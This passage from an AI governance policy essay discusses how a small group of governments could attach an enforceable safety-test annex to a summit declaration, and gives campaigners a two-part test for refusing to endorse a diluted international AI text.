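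The annex would contain the clause on failed safety tests, and should also set a penalty for members that break it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and Lenaerts, 2021) models a race between AI developers who can act alone or join a binding agreement to act safely. Voluntary commitments produced good outcomes for society in every short-term race it covers, as long as other members or an institution punished those who broke their word. The model leaves out most of politics, but its result depends on punishment, which the AI texts signed so far have lacked. The six governments could start with a penalty they control, such as excluding a member from shared test results or closing public contracts to a company that trained a model in breach of the annex.

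The order of negotiation may matter too. In the experiments, deciding on the nudge first reduced support for the tax, but deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. If diplomats behave at all similarly, the host should ask governments about the annex before opening the common text for signature. Once they have signed the common text, few governments will want to discuss what it leaves out.

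Using two levels has its own drawbacks. Without the annex, perhaps ten of the other thirty-four governments would have accepted a somewhat stricter common text under pressure, but an official lower level lets them settle for less without embarrassment. Reluctant governments may also refuse to sign unless the annex is removed, because it makes them look half-hearted. The six can then publish the annex separately on the same day, which keeps most of its value.

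### When to refuse a diluted draft

A campaigner who has lost the argument over wording still has to decide whether to endorse the result. A workable test has two parts:

1. Could a critic, using only public information, show within two years that a signer had broken the text?
2. Is the text at least as strong, on the points that matter most, as what the same signers have already accepted?

The campaigner should refuse if the answer to either question is no. The first question excludes texts that critics could never use for entrapment. The second excludes texts that give governments a newer, weaker standard to cite instead of the old one.

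The Paris summit statement and the New Delhi declaration fail both parts of the test for the governments that had signed at Seoul. The companies' Seoul commitments pass the first part, since anyone could see by February 2025 which companies had published no safety framework. Even the Helsinki Final Act passes that part, because governments promised to publish the text and to meet in Belgrade in 1977. The Paris Call fails it only because its signers set no date for publishing the evaluation findings they promised.

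The test works best if campaigners announce it before the draft is final. They can tell the host that they will endorse the text if it includes a date for publishing test results, and criticise it if it doesn't. A host who wants their support then knows how to get it, and a date is much easier to agree to than a ban. If campaigners reveal their conditions only after the signing, they gain nothing by refusing to endorse the text.

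The best objection to the test is that it would have led campaigners to reject texts that turned out to be useful. The Bletchley declaration would have failed it, although the summit helped scientists and testing institutes work together. The Vienna Convention on ozone would probably have failed too, but it gave governments a forum for negotiating the Montreal Protocol. People can't foresee from a draft's wording which meetings, institutions and friendships between officials will follow.

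Campaigners can refuse to endorse a text without boycotting the meeting or trying to stop governments from signing. Britain could have founded its safety institute without a campaigner's name on the declaration. A campaigner's endorsement mainly reassures people that the text is adequate, and that reassurance may do harm when the text is weak.

This answer fails when a government needs campaigners' support to get even a weak text past reluctant colleagues. Refusal could then destroy a forum that might have produced a better text two years later. A campaigner with good evidence that this is the situation should compare the draft with no text at all, and may be right to endorse it while saying publicly what it lacks. But hosts have a strong incentive to claim this about their own draft, and a campaigner who believes them each time will never refuse one.
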